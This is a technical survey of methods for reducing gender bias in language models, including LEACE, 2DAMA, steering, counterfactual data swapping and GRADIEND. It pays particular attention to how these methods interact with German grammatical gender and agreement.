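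Even a linear classifier can bring some of the bias back. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's vectors for short English biographies, then used the vectors to predict each person's profession. They compared how often the predictions were correct for women and men in the same profession. Removing gender reduced the gap between these rates from 0.198 to 0.084, while overall accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. When they refitted the profession classifier to the changed vectors, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent, but the gap rose again to 0.158.

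A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the averages over all biographies, not within each profession. The averages for female and male nurses can still differ if those for female and male surgeons differ in the opposite direction. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this overall condition from a stricter one that must hold within each group. Similarly, German masculine and feminine nouns might have the same average overall but different averages within a grammatical case, such as the nominative.

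The part-of-speech experiments also show that removing a property a model uses can make its predictions much worse. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to every layer of seven next-word models, one layer after another. The prediction error of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Gender is a narrower property than part of speech, so removing it would probably do less damage, but the forms of German articles and adjectives often depend on it.

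SPLINCE, a newer method, adds to LEACE the condition that the vectors keep their covariance with a second label that the user wants to preserve. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) groups SPLINCE with LEACE because both work on covariances, whereas INLP and the related RLACE work against a trained predictor. For German, the second label could be grammatical gender. That would preserve the linear link between the vectors and grammatical gender, but it would not guarantee correct articles.

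### Keeping grammatical gender in Spanish, French and German

Zhou and colleagues took a more careful approach to static embeddings in Spanish and French. The ordinary gender direction and the grammatical one had a cosine of 0.389, so they overlapped only partly. The researchers therefore edited the vectors only along the semantic direction, which excludes the grammatical part. They removed this semantic component from nouns for objects but kept it in job titles, because "doctora" refers to a woman.

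Zhou and colleagues wanted the masculine and feminine forms of a job title to sit symmetrically on the semantic axis. If "profesor" is at 0.3 on the male side and "profesora" at 0.7 on the female side, moving both by 0.2 towards the male side puts them 0.5 from zero on opposite sides. This doesn't change the distance between them or the grammatical part of either vector. Another version centres the pair on the vector for the English word "professor" instead of zero. Zhou and colleagues also tried removing bias from English embeddings first and then aligning the Spanish or French embeddings with them.

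The best version combined this alignment with a shift around zero. It reduced the measured asymmetry between job titles from 3.69 to 0.31 in Spanish and from 2.34 to 0.24 in French. This is unsurprising because the method makes the titles symmetrical on an axis closely related to the one the test uses. More independent evidence comes from a translation task in which a program had to find "doctora" by adding and subtracting the vectors for the English "good" and "doctor" and the feminine Spanish "buena".

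The task score is 1 if the correct word ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second, and so on. The average rose from 0.21 to 0.35 for feminine Spanish titles and fell from 0.69 to 0.64 for masculine ones, so about 60 percent of the gap remained. Because the task involves matching an adjective with a noun, it is closer to grammatical agreement than most debiasing tests, but it covers only 58 Spanish and 23 French occupations and no complete sentences.

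Prokosch's bachelor's thesis at LMU Munich, *Examining and Mitigating Gender Bias in German Word Embeddings* (2023), applied the method to German. It used a plane to represent the three grammatical genders, and neuter nouns did not simply lie between masculine and feminine ones. The plane predicted a noun's grammatical gender correctly in 94 percent of test cases for FastText embeddings, which use pieces of words, and in 90 percent for GloVe embeddings, which do not. FastText probably benefits from endings such as "-chen", which marks neuter nouns. Both versions wrongly classed "Junge" (boy) as feminine.

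These are the results for FastText:

| Version | Asymmetry between job titles | Agreement with human ratings of word similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.64 | 0.713 |
| Aligned with debiased English | 4.06 | 0.709 |
| Shifted around zero | 1.90 | 0.713 |
| Shifted around the English word | 1.26 | 0.713 |
| Aligned, then shifted around the English word | 0.38 | 0.709 |
| Aligned, then shifted around zero | 0.28 | 0.709 |

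The large drop in the last two rows is encouraging, but this is a small student project. Prokosch changed only about 50 job words and also tested the result on job words. With GloVe, the shift around zero reduced the asymmetry only slightly, from 1.47 to 1.37. The thesis did not test agreement in sentences, so the method's effect on German grammar is unknown.

Making masculine and feminine forms symmetrical may also not be the right goal. For five job titles in FastText, the feminine form leaned towards female words by 0.39 to 0.50, while the masculine form was only 0.04 to 0.12 from neutral, possibly because a word like "Arzt" (doctor) often covers women too. Making the pair symmetrical moves "Arzt" further towards men. Prokosch compares this effect to that of gender-fair language, and it suits writers who use pair forms. But it would misrepresent a noun such as "Bürger" (citizen), which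 German newspapers use almost entirely as a generic masculine.

### 2DAMA: erasing stereotypes and protecting factual gender

2DAMA, the dual debiasing method of Limisiewicz and colleagues, applies LEACE inside a next-word model and also tries to protect factual gender information. It builds on their earlier method, DAMA (Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation), which writes the removal into the model's weights, so running the edited model takes no extra steps.

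The researchers put 219 English professions into 11 sentence openings, such as "The salesperson laughed because". For each opening, they record the vector that enters a feed-forward layer, the part of a model layer that processes each position separately. They then search for the output vector that would make a gendered word such as "he" or "she" most probable. LEACE computes a projection that removes the correlation between what the layer computes from the profession and this gendered output. Multiplying the layer's weights by the projection makes the change permanent. Because the unwanted signal is a long vector rather than a label with two values, LEACE can remove hundreds of directions per layer.

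To find out what it should protect, 2DAMA uses the same openings with words whose gender is a fact, such as "king" and "queen". The theory behind the protection is a theorem about a representation X, a bias signal Z_b and a factual signal Z_f. If LEACE finds the projection P with the smallest change to X that satisfies

Cov(PX, Z_b) = 0,

then the factual signal is unaffected:

Cov(PX, Z_f) = Cov(X, Z_f).

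The theorem assumes that the two signals are independent once X is known, and that X is correlated with them through subspaces at right angles. The proof also assumes that whitening preserves right angles, which it generally does not, so it is safer to read the theorem as requiring the subspaces to be at right angles after whitening. Limisiewicz and colleagues consider the independence assumption unlikely to hold in a real model, and their practical method lacks the theorem's guarantee, as they state explicitly in an earlier version of the paper.

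In practice, 2DAMA compares how strongly each dimension of the combined signal is tied to stereotypes and to factual gender. It keeps a dimension if the stereotype part is less than t times the factual part, where t is a threshold. The paper describes this rule in two opposite ways, but only this version fits the results. At t = 0.05, the factual part has to be more than 20 times as large as the stereotype part, while at t = 1 it only has to be larger.

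Factual gender was concentrated in a few strong dimensions, while stereotypes were spread over many weak ones. This makes it easier to remove stereotypes selectively, but the separation was far from complete. In the first edited layer of Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA erased 712 dimensions and kept 12. Across the 12 edited layers, it removed about 99 percent of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 54 to 69 percent of the covariance with factual gender.

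To measure the effect on behaviour, the researchers took professions and other nouns for people that they had not used in the edit. Human annotators had rated each word from −1 (female) to 1 (male), once for stereotype (x_s) and once for factual gender (x_f). The researchers then fitted

P("he") − P("she") = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b

A useful edit lowers the stereotype coefficient a_s and leaves the factual coefficient a_f high.

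| Model | a_s: original | a_s: LEACE, no protection | a_s: 2DAMA | a_f: original | a_f: LEACE, no protection | a_f: 2DAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.118 | 0.128 | 0.311 | 0.171 | 0.187 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.098 | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.159 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.084 | 0.140 | 0.333 | 0.157 | 0.209 |

In Llama 2 13B, 2DAMA cut the influence of stereotypes by 51 percent and that of factual gender by 36 percent. Before the edit, the model's preference for "he" over "she" differed by 64 percentage points between a factually male and a factually female word with the same stereotype rating. Afterwards, it differed by 41 points.

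2DAMA protects factual gender partly by editing less. In Llama 3 8B, it kept more factual gender than the unprotected edit but also more of the stereotype, and its ratio of factual to stereotype influence was lower (1.5 against 1.9). 2DAMA's ratio was slightly higher in Llama 2 13B (1.7 against 1.6), and the ratios were almost identical in Llama 2 7B. The method lets a developer choose between preserving factual gender and removing the stereotype, but the English results are weak evidence that it separates the two better than plain LEACE does.

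General abilities declined little in Llama 2 13B. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 19.68 to 19.90. The 7B model's perplexity rose more, from 21.28 to 23.66.

### English-to-German translation after the edit

Limisiewicz and colleagues also edited ALMA-R, a 13-billion-parameter translation model based on Llama 2. Their German prompts required the model to choose an article in each of the four grammatical cases, for example between "den" and "die" after "Kennen Sie" (do you know) and between "des" and "der" after "Das Gehalt" (the salary).

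They tested the result on WinoMT, a set of English sentences in which a pronoun shows the gender of a person with a named occupation. The German translation should use the matching form of the job title. The F1 score combines missed and wrong forms into one measure. The stereotype gap is the difference in F1 between people who fit the stereotype for their job and people who do not, and the gender gap is F1 for men minus F1 for women. COMET and chrF measure overall translation quality on other texts, and higher is better for both.

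| Version of ALMA-R | Stereotype gap | Gender gap | COMET into German | chrF into German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.5 | 3.7 | 86.7 | 58.1 |
| LEACE, no protection | 20.5 | 10.0 | 85.3 | 55.4 |
| 2DAMA, t = 0.05 | 22.6 | 3.3 | 85.1 | 54.8 |
| 2DAMA, t = 1 | 22.1 | −10.1 | 85.4 | 55.4 |

With t = 0.05, 2DAMA reduced the stereotype gap by about a quarter and kept the gender gap near zero, which the unprotected edit did not. This is the best evidence for protecting factual gender. At t = 1, the gender gap was −10.1, meaning that the model translated women's job titles more accurately than men's, and the imbalance was larger than before the edit. The researchers read this as a further improvement, but the ideal gap is zero.

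The paper reports only these gaps, not how often the German forms were correct. A gap can shrink because the model gets better at unexpected cases or because it gets worse at stereotypical ones. If scores fell from 90 and 60 to 75 and 53, for example, the gap would shrink from 30 to 22 even though the model did worse on both groups. The size of the reduction is also uncertain, because a separate comparison in the same paper, apparently with the same settings, gives a stereotype gap of 14.4 instead of 22.6.

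Results differed on BUG, which consists of naturally occurring sentences. The original stereotype gap was only 7.8, and 2DAMA at t = 0.05 reduced it to 4.4. The model's main problem on such text was that it handled women's job titles worse than men's, and the edit reduced this gender gap only from 32.5 to 27.8.

Translation quality fell mainly when the model translated into German, where chrF dropped by 3.3 points. Translation from German into English stayed almost the same (57.0 to 56.7). Limisiewicz and colleagues suggest that the reference translations may contain more men than women and so favour a biased model. That may explain part of the loss, but wrong articles and adjective endings would also lower the score. The paper does not include a test of grammatical agreement, which could distinguish between the two explanations.

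Edits did not transfer reliably between languages. Editing with English prompts reduced the German stereotype gap only from 30.5 to 28.5, so developers cannot expect debiasing in English to fix a model's German. Editing with German prompts reduced the Czech stereotype gap from 26.3 to 15.1 but raised the Czech gender gap from 2.1 to 21.6. A developer who edits a multilingual model for German therefore has to test it in its other languages too.

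### Steering a model while it runs

Steering changes a model's internal representations while it produces text but leaves its weights unchanged, so a developer can switch steering off or use it only for certain tasks. 2DAMA and GRADIEND both change the weights, and GRADIEND uses training gradients to decide which ones to change.

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, developed a version for eight chat models with 1.8 to 13 billion weights. They gave each model English sentences about a person and asked which gender the sentence indicated. They scored each prompt by subtracting the probability of male answers from that of female answers. They then averaged the model's representations separately for prompts with female and male scores, counting stronger scores more heavily and using neutral prompts as the zero point. The steering vector is the difference between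 the two averages.

Earlier methods often added a fixed amount of the vector to every representation, which corrects some inputs too much and others too little. Cyberey and colleagues instead measure how far each representation extends along the vector and subtract that amount. They use the same projection as in the spoon and fork example and apply it at one layer to every token of the input.

The bias score, which measures how far the answers are from an equal split between female and male, fell in all eight models. It dropped from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral Nemo 12B, but only from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.63 to 0.37 in OLMo 2 7B. A steering vector from the usual method, a plain difference between averages, lowered the Llama score only to 0.60.

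A score near zero is not entirely desirable, because Cyberey and colleagues replaced gender-defining words with neutral ones in only half of their sentences. Most of the others state the person's gender, so the right answer is "female" or "male", and a model that gives both the same probability has lost factual gender information. Their additional pronoun task is a fairer test because it uses sentences in which nothing indicates the person's gender, such as one about a surgeon who reassures a patient.

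In *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, You, Nikeghbal and Diesner (2026) work with individual neurons and include neutral wording such as "they" as a third category. They ran feminine, masculine and neutral English sentences through Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and looked for neurons that were clearly more active for one category than for the other two. They then asked the models to rewrite sentences in one of the three forms while switching off the neurons for the other two.

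According to You and colleagues, this controlled the gender of the output more precisely than two earlier neuron methods, producing fewer words from the unwanted categories while keeping text quality stable. However, the prompt already asked for the chosen form, so the experiment shows that the neurons can help the model follow an instruction, not that switching them off would remove stereotypes from an ordinary answer. Veloso and Schütze's experiment on the same Llama model is a reason for caution, because switching off neurons tied to stereotypes also made the model's answers about stated gender less accurate.

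On the larger dataset, most of the gender neurons were in the first one to three layers, whereas 2DAMA and the steering vectors of Cyberey and colleagues act on much later layers. The early neurons probably respond to gendered words in the input, such as pronouns and job titles, while the later layers help to choose the next word. Both experiments used English. In German, neurons that respond to feminine words might also respond to the article and adjective in "die neue Gabel" (the new fork), and switching them off could disturb the grammar of sentences that don't mention people.

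## Changing weights by retraining and by targeted edits

A developer who wants a lasting change can train a model further on text with weaker stereotypes, or look for the weights behind a stereotype and adjust them directly. Suitable text is easy to produce in English, but in German it is hard to change a person's gender in a sentence without breaking the grammar.

### Swapping gender in the training text

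Lu, Mardziel and colleagues proposed counterfactual data augmentation in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018). A program copies the training text, swaps the gendered words in the copy and adds the copy to the original. If the original mentions 80 male engineers and 20 female ones, the enlarged text mentions 100 of each, so those sentences no longer associate engineers with men more than with women.

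In the simplest version, the program swaps the words in each of 124 pairs. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "the woman cleaned the kitchen" becoming "the man cleaned the kitchen". A more careful version leaves a word unchanged if it refers to somebody named in the text, so "Queen Elizabeth" does not become "King Elizabeth". It also checks the part of speech, because "her" can correspond to either "his" or "him".

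Plain swapping produces few errors in English. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports errors in 22 of the 500 swapped sentences checked (4.4 percent). Most were pronouns that no longer matched a name.

A correct swap has an advantage over projection because it keeps gender information available to the model. "Die Ärztin sagte, dass sie" and "Der Arzt sagte, dass er" are both good German, and a model trained on both still learns which pronoun goes with which noun. The swap changes only the balance between women and men in each context.

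Other kinds of retraining lack this advantage. *FairDistillation* (Delobelle and Berendt, 2022) trains a small model to imitate the predictions of a larger one, but first replaces the probabilities of "he" and "she" with their average. If the larger model gives "he" 60 percent and "she" 20 percent, the small model is trained to give each 40 percent. Delobelle and Berendt tested this in English and Dutch. The averaging applies even to sentences that state the person's gender, so in German it would push "er" and "sie" towards equal probability even after "Die Ärztin sagte, dass". The small model can also train on the original words, which should partly counteract this effect.

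A German swap has to change more words than an English one. These are the changes when both people in "Der neue Arzt und sein Kollege" (the new doctor and his colleague) become women:

| Original | Swapped | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Der | Die | The article agrees with "Ärztin" |
| neue | neue | The adjective has the same form after "der" and "die" here |
| Arzt | Ärztin | The noun gets a new vowel and a new ending |
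| und | und | The word has no gender |
| sein | ihre | The stem shows the doctor's gender, the ending the colleague's |
| Kollege | Kollegin | The noun gets a new ending |

The possessive is the hardest word because it depends on the gender of both people. Changing only the doctor to a woman gives "ihr Kollege", while changing only the colleague gives "seine Kollegin". Case also affects which words change. In the accusative, "den neuen Arzt und seinen Kollegen" becomes "die neue Ärztin und ihre Kollegin", and only "und" stays the same.

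A word list is not enough to make German articles and possessives agree with swapped nouns. The German list in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models* by Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023) pairs "Arzt" with "Ärztin", "Kollege" with "Kollegin" and "seine" with "ihre", but lacks the pairs "der"/"die" and "sein"/"ihr". Swapping words with this list would turn "Der neue Arzt und sein Kollege" into "Der neue Ärztin und sein Kollegin", where "Der" and "sein" are wrong. Adding "der" and "die" to the list would cause new errors, such as changing "die Gabel" (the fork) to "der Gabel".

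Plurals and the generic masculine also cause problems. "Lehrer" is both singular and plural, so the list would turn "Die Lehrer streiken" (the teachers are on strike) into "Die Lehrerin streiken", which pairs a singular noun with a plural verb. Even the correct plural, "Die Lehrerinnen streiken", changes the meaning if the original sentence was about teachers of any gender.

### Restoring agreement after a swap

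Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, developed a method that repairs the rest of the sentence. It has four steps, shown here for the Spanish "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled):

1. Software finds each word's dictionary form and grammatical features, and draws a tree that links each word to the one it depends on.
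2. The program changes the gender of one noun for a person, here "ingeniero", from masculine to feminine.
3. A statistical model works out which other words have to change gender.
4. Another program writes the new forms, which gives "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta".

The third step is the core of the method. It compares all possible combinations of grammatical features and picks the most probable one:

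P(m | T, p) ∝ Π φ(mᵢ) · ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ | pᵢ, pⱼ, ℓ)

Here m is the list of features for all the words, T is the tree, and p is the list of parts of speech. The product runs over every link in the tree, and ℓ is the type of link, such as adjective to noun. ψ is large if the features of two linked words fit together. φ is a constant greater than 1 if a word keeps its original features and 1 if it does not, so the model changes a word only when this improves the fit between linked words enough to outweigh φ.

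In an invented example, φ is 2.7 for an unchanged word and 1 for a changed one, while ψ is 0.1 for a feminine noun with a masculine adjective and 2 for a matching pair. Leaving the adjective masculine scores 2.7 × 0.1 = 0.27 and making it feminine scores 1 × 2 = 2, so the model changes it. The model can learn ψ from ordinary grammatical sentences, which matters because no collection of correctly swapped sentences existed.

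To test the method, native speakers swapped 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand. The baseline was a short set of hand-written agreement rules.

| | Changes that were correct | Necessary changes found | Correct word forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, rules | 97% | 51% | 86% |
| Spanish, statistical model | 93% | 74% | 90% |
| Hebrew, rules | 89% | 40% | 84% |
| Hebrew, statistical model | 87% | 62% | 87% |

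The model found many more of the necessary changes than the rules did, but it still missed about a quarter of them in Spanish and more than a third in Hebrew. It had trouble with nouns joined by "and". In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and writer), it failed to link both nouns to the same man.

Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models in Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian on a million Wikipedia sentences per language. They compared training on the original text, a version with plain swaps and a version with repaired swaps. They measured stereotyping as the difference between the log probabilities of phrases such as "El ingeniero bueno" (the good male engineer) and "La ingeniera buena" (the good female engineer). The repaired swaps reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. This measure counts any preference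 for the masculine as stereotyping, so it cannot distinguish a stereotype about engineers from the generic masculine.

The log probabilities for one Spanish noun show why the repair matters. Values closer to zero mean that a phrase is more probable.

| Phrase | Original text | Plain swaps | Repaired swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| El ingeniero bueno (correct) | −27.6 | −27.8 | −28.5 |
| La ingeniera buena (correct) | −31.3 | −31.6 | −30.5 |
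| El ingeniera bueno (wrong) | −32.2 | −27.1 | −33.5 |
| La ingeniero buena (wrong) | −33.2 | −32.8 | −33.6 |

Repaired swaps reduced the gap between the two correct phrases from 3.7 to 2.0, while plain swaps left it about the same, at 3.8. (The paper gives 6.2 for plain swaps, which does not follow from its figures for the phrases.) The model also learned to mismatch genders from the plain-swapped training text, so the most probable of the four phrases became "El ingeniera bueno", which has a masculine article and adjective but a feminine noun.

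On average, the repair reduces stereotyping "without any sacrifice to grammaticality", though the paper's abstract makes this claim without the qualification. Hebrew was the exception, where the repaired swaps preserved grammar no better than plain ones. The grammar test also covers only short phrases with an article, a noun and an adjective.

No German version of the method appears to have been published. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) applied it to translation into Spanish, French and Italian. German would be harder because the stem of a third-person singular possessive depends on the possessor's gender. The Spanish "su" means both "his" and "her", and French and Italian possessives agree only with the thing or person possessed. In "der neue Arzt und sein Kollege", the stem of "sein" depends on the doctor, but the grammatical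 tree links the word to "Kollege". The method has no information about which words refer to the same person, so it would have no basis for changing "sein" to "ihr" when it makes the doctor female.

*Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) describes a program that swaps the gendered words in an English sentence, then uses a translation model to translate it into the target language. The translation is likely to be grammatical, but it can introduce new stereotypes, as happened with "secretary" in *GG-BBQ*.

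### Swapped text in German models

Two studies have trained models on German text with plain swaps. Reusens and colleagues added swapped sentences to a tenth of the German Wikipedia and trained multilingual BERT further on the result, using three random seeds. To test the model, they translated three samples of 40 sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs, where the ideal score is 50 percent.

After training on swapped German text, the German gender score fell from 60.9 to 54.5 percent. This is closer to 50, but with at most 120 different pairs, a single score has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Training on swapped English or Dutch text lowered the German score slightly further, to 53.3 and 53.0. Two projection methods came closer to 50 than the German swaps did. INLP reached 47.7, and SentenceDebias, which subtracts a bias direction from the representations of whole sentences, reached 50.0.

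Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Debias*, tested multilingual BERT and XLM-R with swapped text, again from Wikipedia. They also tried Self-Debias, which compares a model's normal predictions with those it makes after a sentence announcing a discriminatory text, and then lowers the probability of words that the announcement made more likely. Their full method combines swapped text in five languages with translated versions of Self-Debias. These are the distances of the German gender scores from 50:

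| Version | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Swapped German text | 12.7 | 1.4 |
| Swapped text in five languages | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Translated Self-Debias only | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| Full method, all weights trained | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Full method, small added modules (adapters) trained | 11.9 | 4.7 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that multilingual debiasing works better than debiasing in one language. The German figures do not consistently support this, since swapped German text gave the best result for XLM-R but the worst for multilingual BERT. Liang and colleagues trained each version with a single random seed, so some of these differences may be chance. The scores also don't show the direction of the bias, so an increase from 8.5 to 12.7 could mean either a stronger stereotype or a bias in the opposite direction.

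For multilingual BERT, swapped German text reduced the measured bias in one study and increased it in the other. The studies used different word lists, amounts of text and translations of the test, and any of these could explain the conflict. Neither study checked grammatical agreement. Liang and colleagues translated their word list from English, which has no gendered articles, so their swaps probably left many German articles unchanged, as Reusens and colleagues' swaps did. A model could move closer to 50 on such a test while wrongly learning that "der Ärztin" can be the subject of a sentence.

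### Finding and changing a few weights

Retraining can change every weight in a model, even if only a few affect a stereotype. In *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes*, Lutz, Choenni and colleagues (2024) looked for those few by comparing two models that differ only in their stereotypes.

The researchers started with an English BERT model with 110 million weights and a set of Wikipedia sentences that each contained one word for a woman or man and one stereotyped word, such as "programming". To train a stereotypical model, they switched the gender of the first word wherever the sentence went against the stereotype, and to train an anti-stereotypical model, they switched it wherever the sentence fit the stereotype. The two sets of training sentences were otherwise identical.

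| Test | Score without bias | Stereotypical model | Anti-stereotypical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT | 0 | 0.93 | −0.75 |
| StereoSet | 50 | 61.0 | 58.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 50 | 57.9 | 52.8 |

The training reversed the association on WEAT, which shares many words with the training data. On StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the anti-stereotypical model still leaned towards stereotypes, because these tests cover many associations that the training did not address.

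To locate the difference, Lutz and colleagues pruned both models. They repeatedly trained each model, deleted the 10 percent of weights closest to zero and reset the rest, until they had removed up to 40 percent. Almost the same weights remained in both models. Fewer than 0.5 percent, or about half a million at most, remained in only one, and the researchers edited these. Most were in the last layers. A second approach edited the weights that remained in both models but differed most in value, typically a larger share of 10 percent.

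The edit moves each selected weight of the target model towards or past its value in the other model, called the reference:

new weight = w_target + α (w_reference − w_target)

Suppose a weight is 0.8 in the target model and 0.2 in the reference model. With α = 0.5, the weight moves halfway to the reference value, to 0.5. With α = 1, it becomes 0.2, and with α = 2, it moves past the reference value to −0.4. A negative α moves the weight away from the reference value, which is useful if the reference model is the more biased one.

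Editing fewer than 0.5 percent of the weights was enough to control the bias. At α = 2, the stereotype disappeared on WEAT. Changing the same number of random weights had little or no effect, so the choice of weights mattered. Side effects were small for most versions, with perplexity rising by no more than about 0.05 and scores on two language tasks at most about 1 percent below those of the original BERT. However, setting the 10 percent of weights with the largest differences to zero raised perplexity by 9.5. Very strong edits (α ≥ 5 or α ≤ −5) gave inconsistent results on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

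Lutz and colleagues got these results from models they had deliberately made biased. They also tested a model trained on ordinary Wikipedia sentences, which is closer to a developer's situation. Moving its weights away from the stereotypical model (α = −2) removed the bias measured by WEAT, but using the anti-stereotypical model as the reference gave mixed results. They tested only one English model and did not measure whether it still used the right pronoun for a woman or man in the text.

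A German version would need two sets of training sentences with correct grammatical agreement. If simply swapping words left "der Ärztin" in some of them, the two models would also differ in their grammatical mistakes, and some of the selected weights could relate to grammar instead of stereotypes.

### GRADIEND: from gradients to a weight change

*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) avoids training two biased models by using gradients. A gradient has one number for every weight, which shows how much the model's error on a particular prediction would rise if that weight increased slightly. Ordinary training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the error. Drechsel and Herbold presented the method in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, with a wider set of models and tests than in their first preprint.

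Take the sentence "Alice explained the vision as best \_\_\_ could". The method calculates one gradient with the right pronoun, "she", as the answer and one with the swapped pronoun, "he". It then subtracts the second from the first:

∇±W = ∇₊W − ∇₋W

W stands for the model's weights, ∇₊W for the gradient with the right pronoun and ∇₋W for the gradient with the swapped one. In an invented model with two weights, the calculation might look like this:

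| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for "she" | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gradient for "he" | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Difference | 0 | −1.2 |

Weight 1 affects both predictions equally, perhaps because it helps the model predict a pronoun in the gap. The subtraction cancels weight 1 and leaves weight 2, which affects the choice between the pronouns.

Next, a small network called the encoder compresses the gradient for the right pronoun into a single number, h:

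h = tanh(Wₑ · ∇₊W + bₑ)

Wₑ is a list with one learned number per model weight, and bₑ is a single learned number. The function tanh keeps h between −1 and 1. A decoder then expands h into a full list of weight changes, which should match the difference between the gradients as closely as possible:

dec(h) = h · W_d + b_d ≈ ∇±W

W_d and b_d also contain one learned number per model weight, so the encoder and decoder together have about three times as many numbers as the part of the model they edit. Because all the information has to pass through h, training forces h to represent what distinguishes the sentences, which is whether the right answer is "she" or "he".

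In the invented model, let Wₑ be (0, −3), W_d be (0, −1.3), and both b terms be zero. Then h = tanh(1.5) ≈ 0.91, and the decoder gives (0, −1.18), which is close to the true difference of (0, −1.2).

The last step adds the decoded change to the model:

new weights = W + α · dec(h)

Here α sets the strength of the edit. During training, h comes from a sentence, but for the edit the developer chooses its value. With α = 0.1 and h = 0.91, weight 2 falls by about 0.12. According to the gradients, this makes "he" more likely after "Alice" and "she" less likely. The edit pushes the model towards male words if h and α have the same sign, and towards female words if they have opposite signs. At h = 0 only b_d remains, and in the base version of BERT this list alone was a good direction for reducing bias. This is probably because b_d reflects what sentences about women and men have in common, namely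 a weaker link between a name and its pronoun.

Drechsel and Herbold trained GRADIEND on 27,031 sentence patterns from English fiction, which they filled with unambiguously gendered first names. They removed sentences with other gendered words and kept only those in which BERT predicted the right pronoun for each of 100 test names. GRADIEND therefore weakens or strengthens the link between names and pronouns, which is much closer to factual gender than to a stereotype. If the model uses some of the same weights for both, the edit can still reduce stereotypes, but it may also damage the model's knowledge of factual gender.

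### Choosing the strength of the edit

An edit must be strong enough to reduce the bias but not so strong that it damages the model. Drechsel and Herbold made 240 edited versions of each model by combining 15 values of h with 16 values of α. They scored each version on three requirements and multiplied the three scores.

The model must still predict ordinary text well after its weights change. For gap-filling models, the score for this is the share of hidden tokens they predict correctly in neutral sentences. For next-word models, it is 1 / (1 + perplexity), so a perplexity of 19 gives 0.05.

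The model must also give female and male names similar probabilities in sentences such as "My friend, \_\_\_, loves taking care of babies". GPT-4o wrote 500 of these sentences, each based on a stereotype. Finally, the combined probability of female and male names must be high. Otherwise, a broken model that never predicted any name would count as perfectly balanced.

Moderate edits scored best. However, an edited model that no longer connected "Alice" with "she" could still get a high score, because the neutral sentences contain no names or gendered words and the stereotyped sentences do not state anybody's gender. In German, the neutral sentences would contain articles and adjectives for objects, so they could reveal some damage to grammatical agreement, but they would not reveal a wrong pronoun for a female doctor.

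### How GRADIEND compares with other methods

Drechsel and Herbold tested seven English models. Four are gap-filling models (BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa and DistilBERT), and three are next-word models (GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights). They measured bias with StereoSet and with SEAT, a version of WEAT for whole sentences. They checked general abilities with GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks.

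The methods performed differently from model to model, so the paper ranks them on each bias test and averages the ranks. A higher average is better.

| Method | Average rank, both bias tests | Change in GLUE (points) | Change in SuperGLUE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADIEND and INLP together | 0.88 | −0.47 | −1.72 |
| Swapped text and INLP together\* | 0.75 | +0.36 | +1.86 |
| INLP | 0.67 | +0.13 | −0.82 |
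| GRADIEND | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.63 |
| Swapped text\* | 0.44 | +0.45 | +1.37 |
| LEACE | 0.36 | +0.01 | −1.71 |
| GRADIEND, pushed towards female | 0.36 | −0.09 | +0.41 |
| GRADIEND, pushed towards male | 0.32 | +0.94 | −0.35 |
| Original model | 0.17 | – | – |

\* Tested without the two Llama models.

GRADIEND had the best rank of any single method that changes the weights, but its lead over retraining on swapped text was tiny, and the two averages do not cover the same models. INLP alone did clearly better, but it works on representations while the model runs, so a developer has to add it to every program that uses the model. An edited model needs no extra software. Combining GRADIEND and INLP gave the best result but lowered the SuperGLUE score by 1.7 points.

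The two versions that Drechsel and Herbold deliberately biased towards one gender both ranked well above the original models, which casts doubt on the ranking. On StereoSet, the version pushed towards female scored 0.51 and the balanced version 0.50. A test that scores a deliberately one-sided model as highly as a balanced one does not measure balance between women and men. The biased versions may have ranked well because any change to the gender weights weakens the associations in these tests. The ranks also don't show how much a model improved, and Drechsel and Herbold state that no method removed bias completely across the tests.

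GRADIEND worked less well for race and religion. No method produced a statistically significant improvement on SEAT for either. The version trained on words for Asian and White people ranked above the original models (0.58 against 0.44) but lowered the GLUE score by 2.8 points. The version trained on words for Black and White people ranked below the original models, at 0.36.

Drechsel and Herbold attribute the weaker results partly to noisy training data. They had filtered the gender sentences carefully, but the other sets included words with several meanings, such as "Christian", which is also a first name. Each edit also covered only two groups. In the Llama models, many of the words for race and religion consisted of several tokens, and the method does not yet handle such words properly in models that predict the next word.

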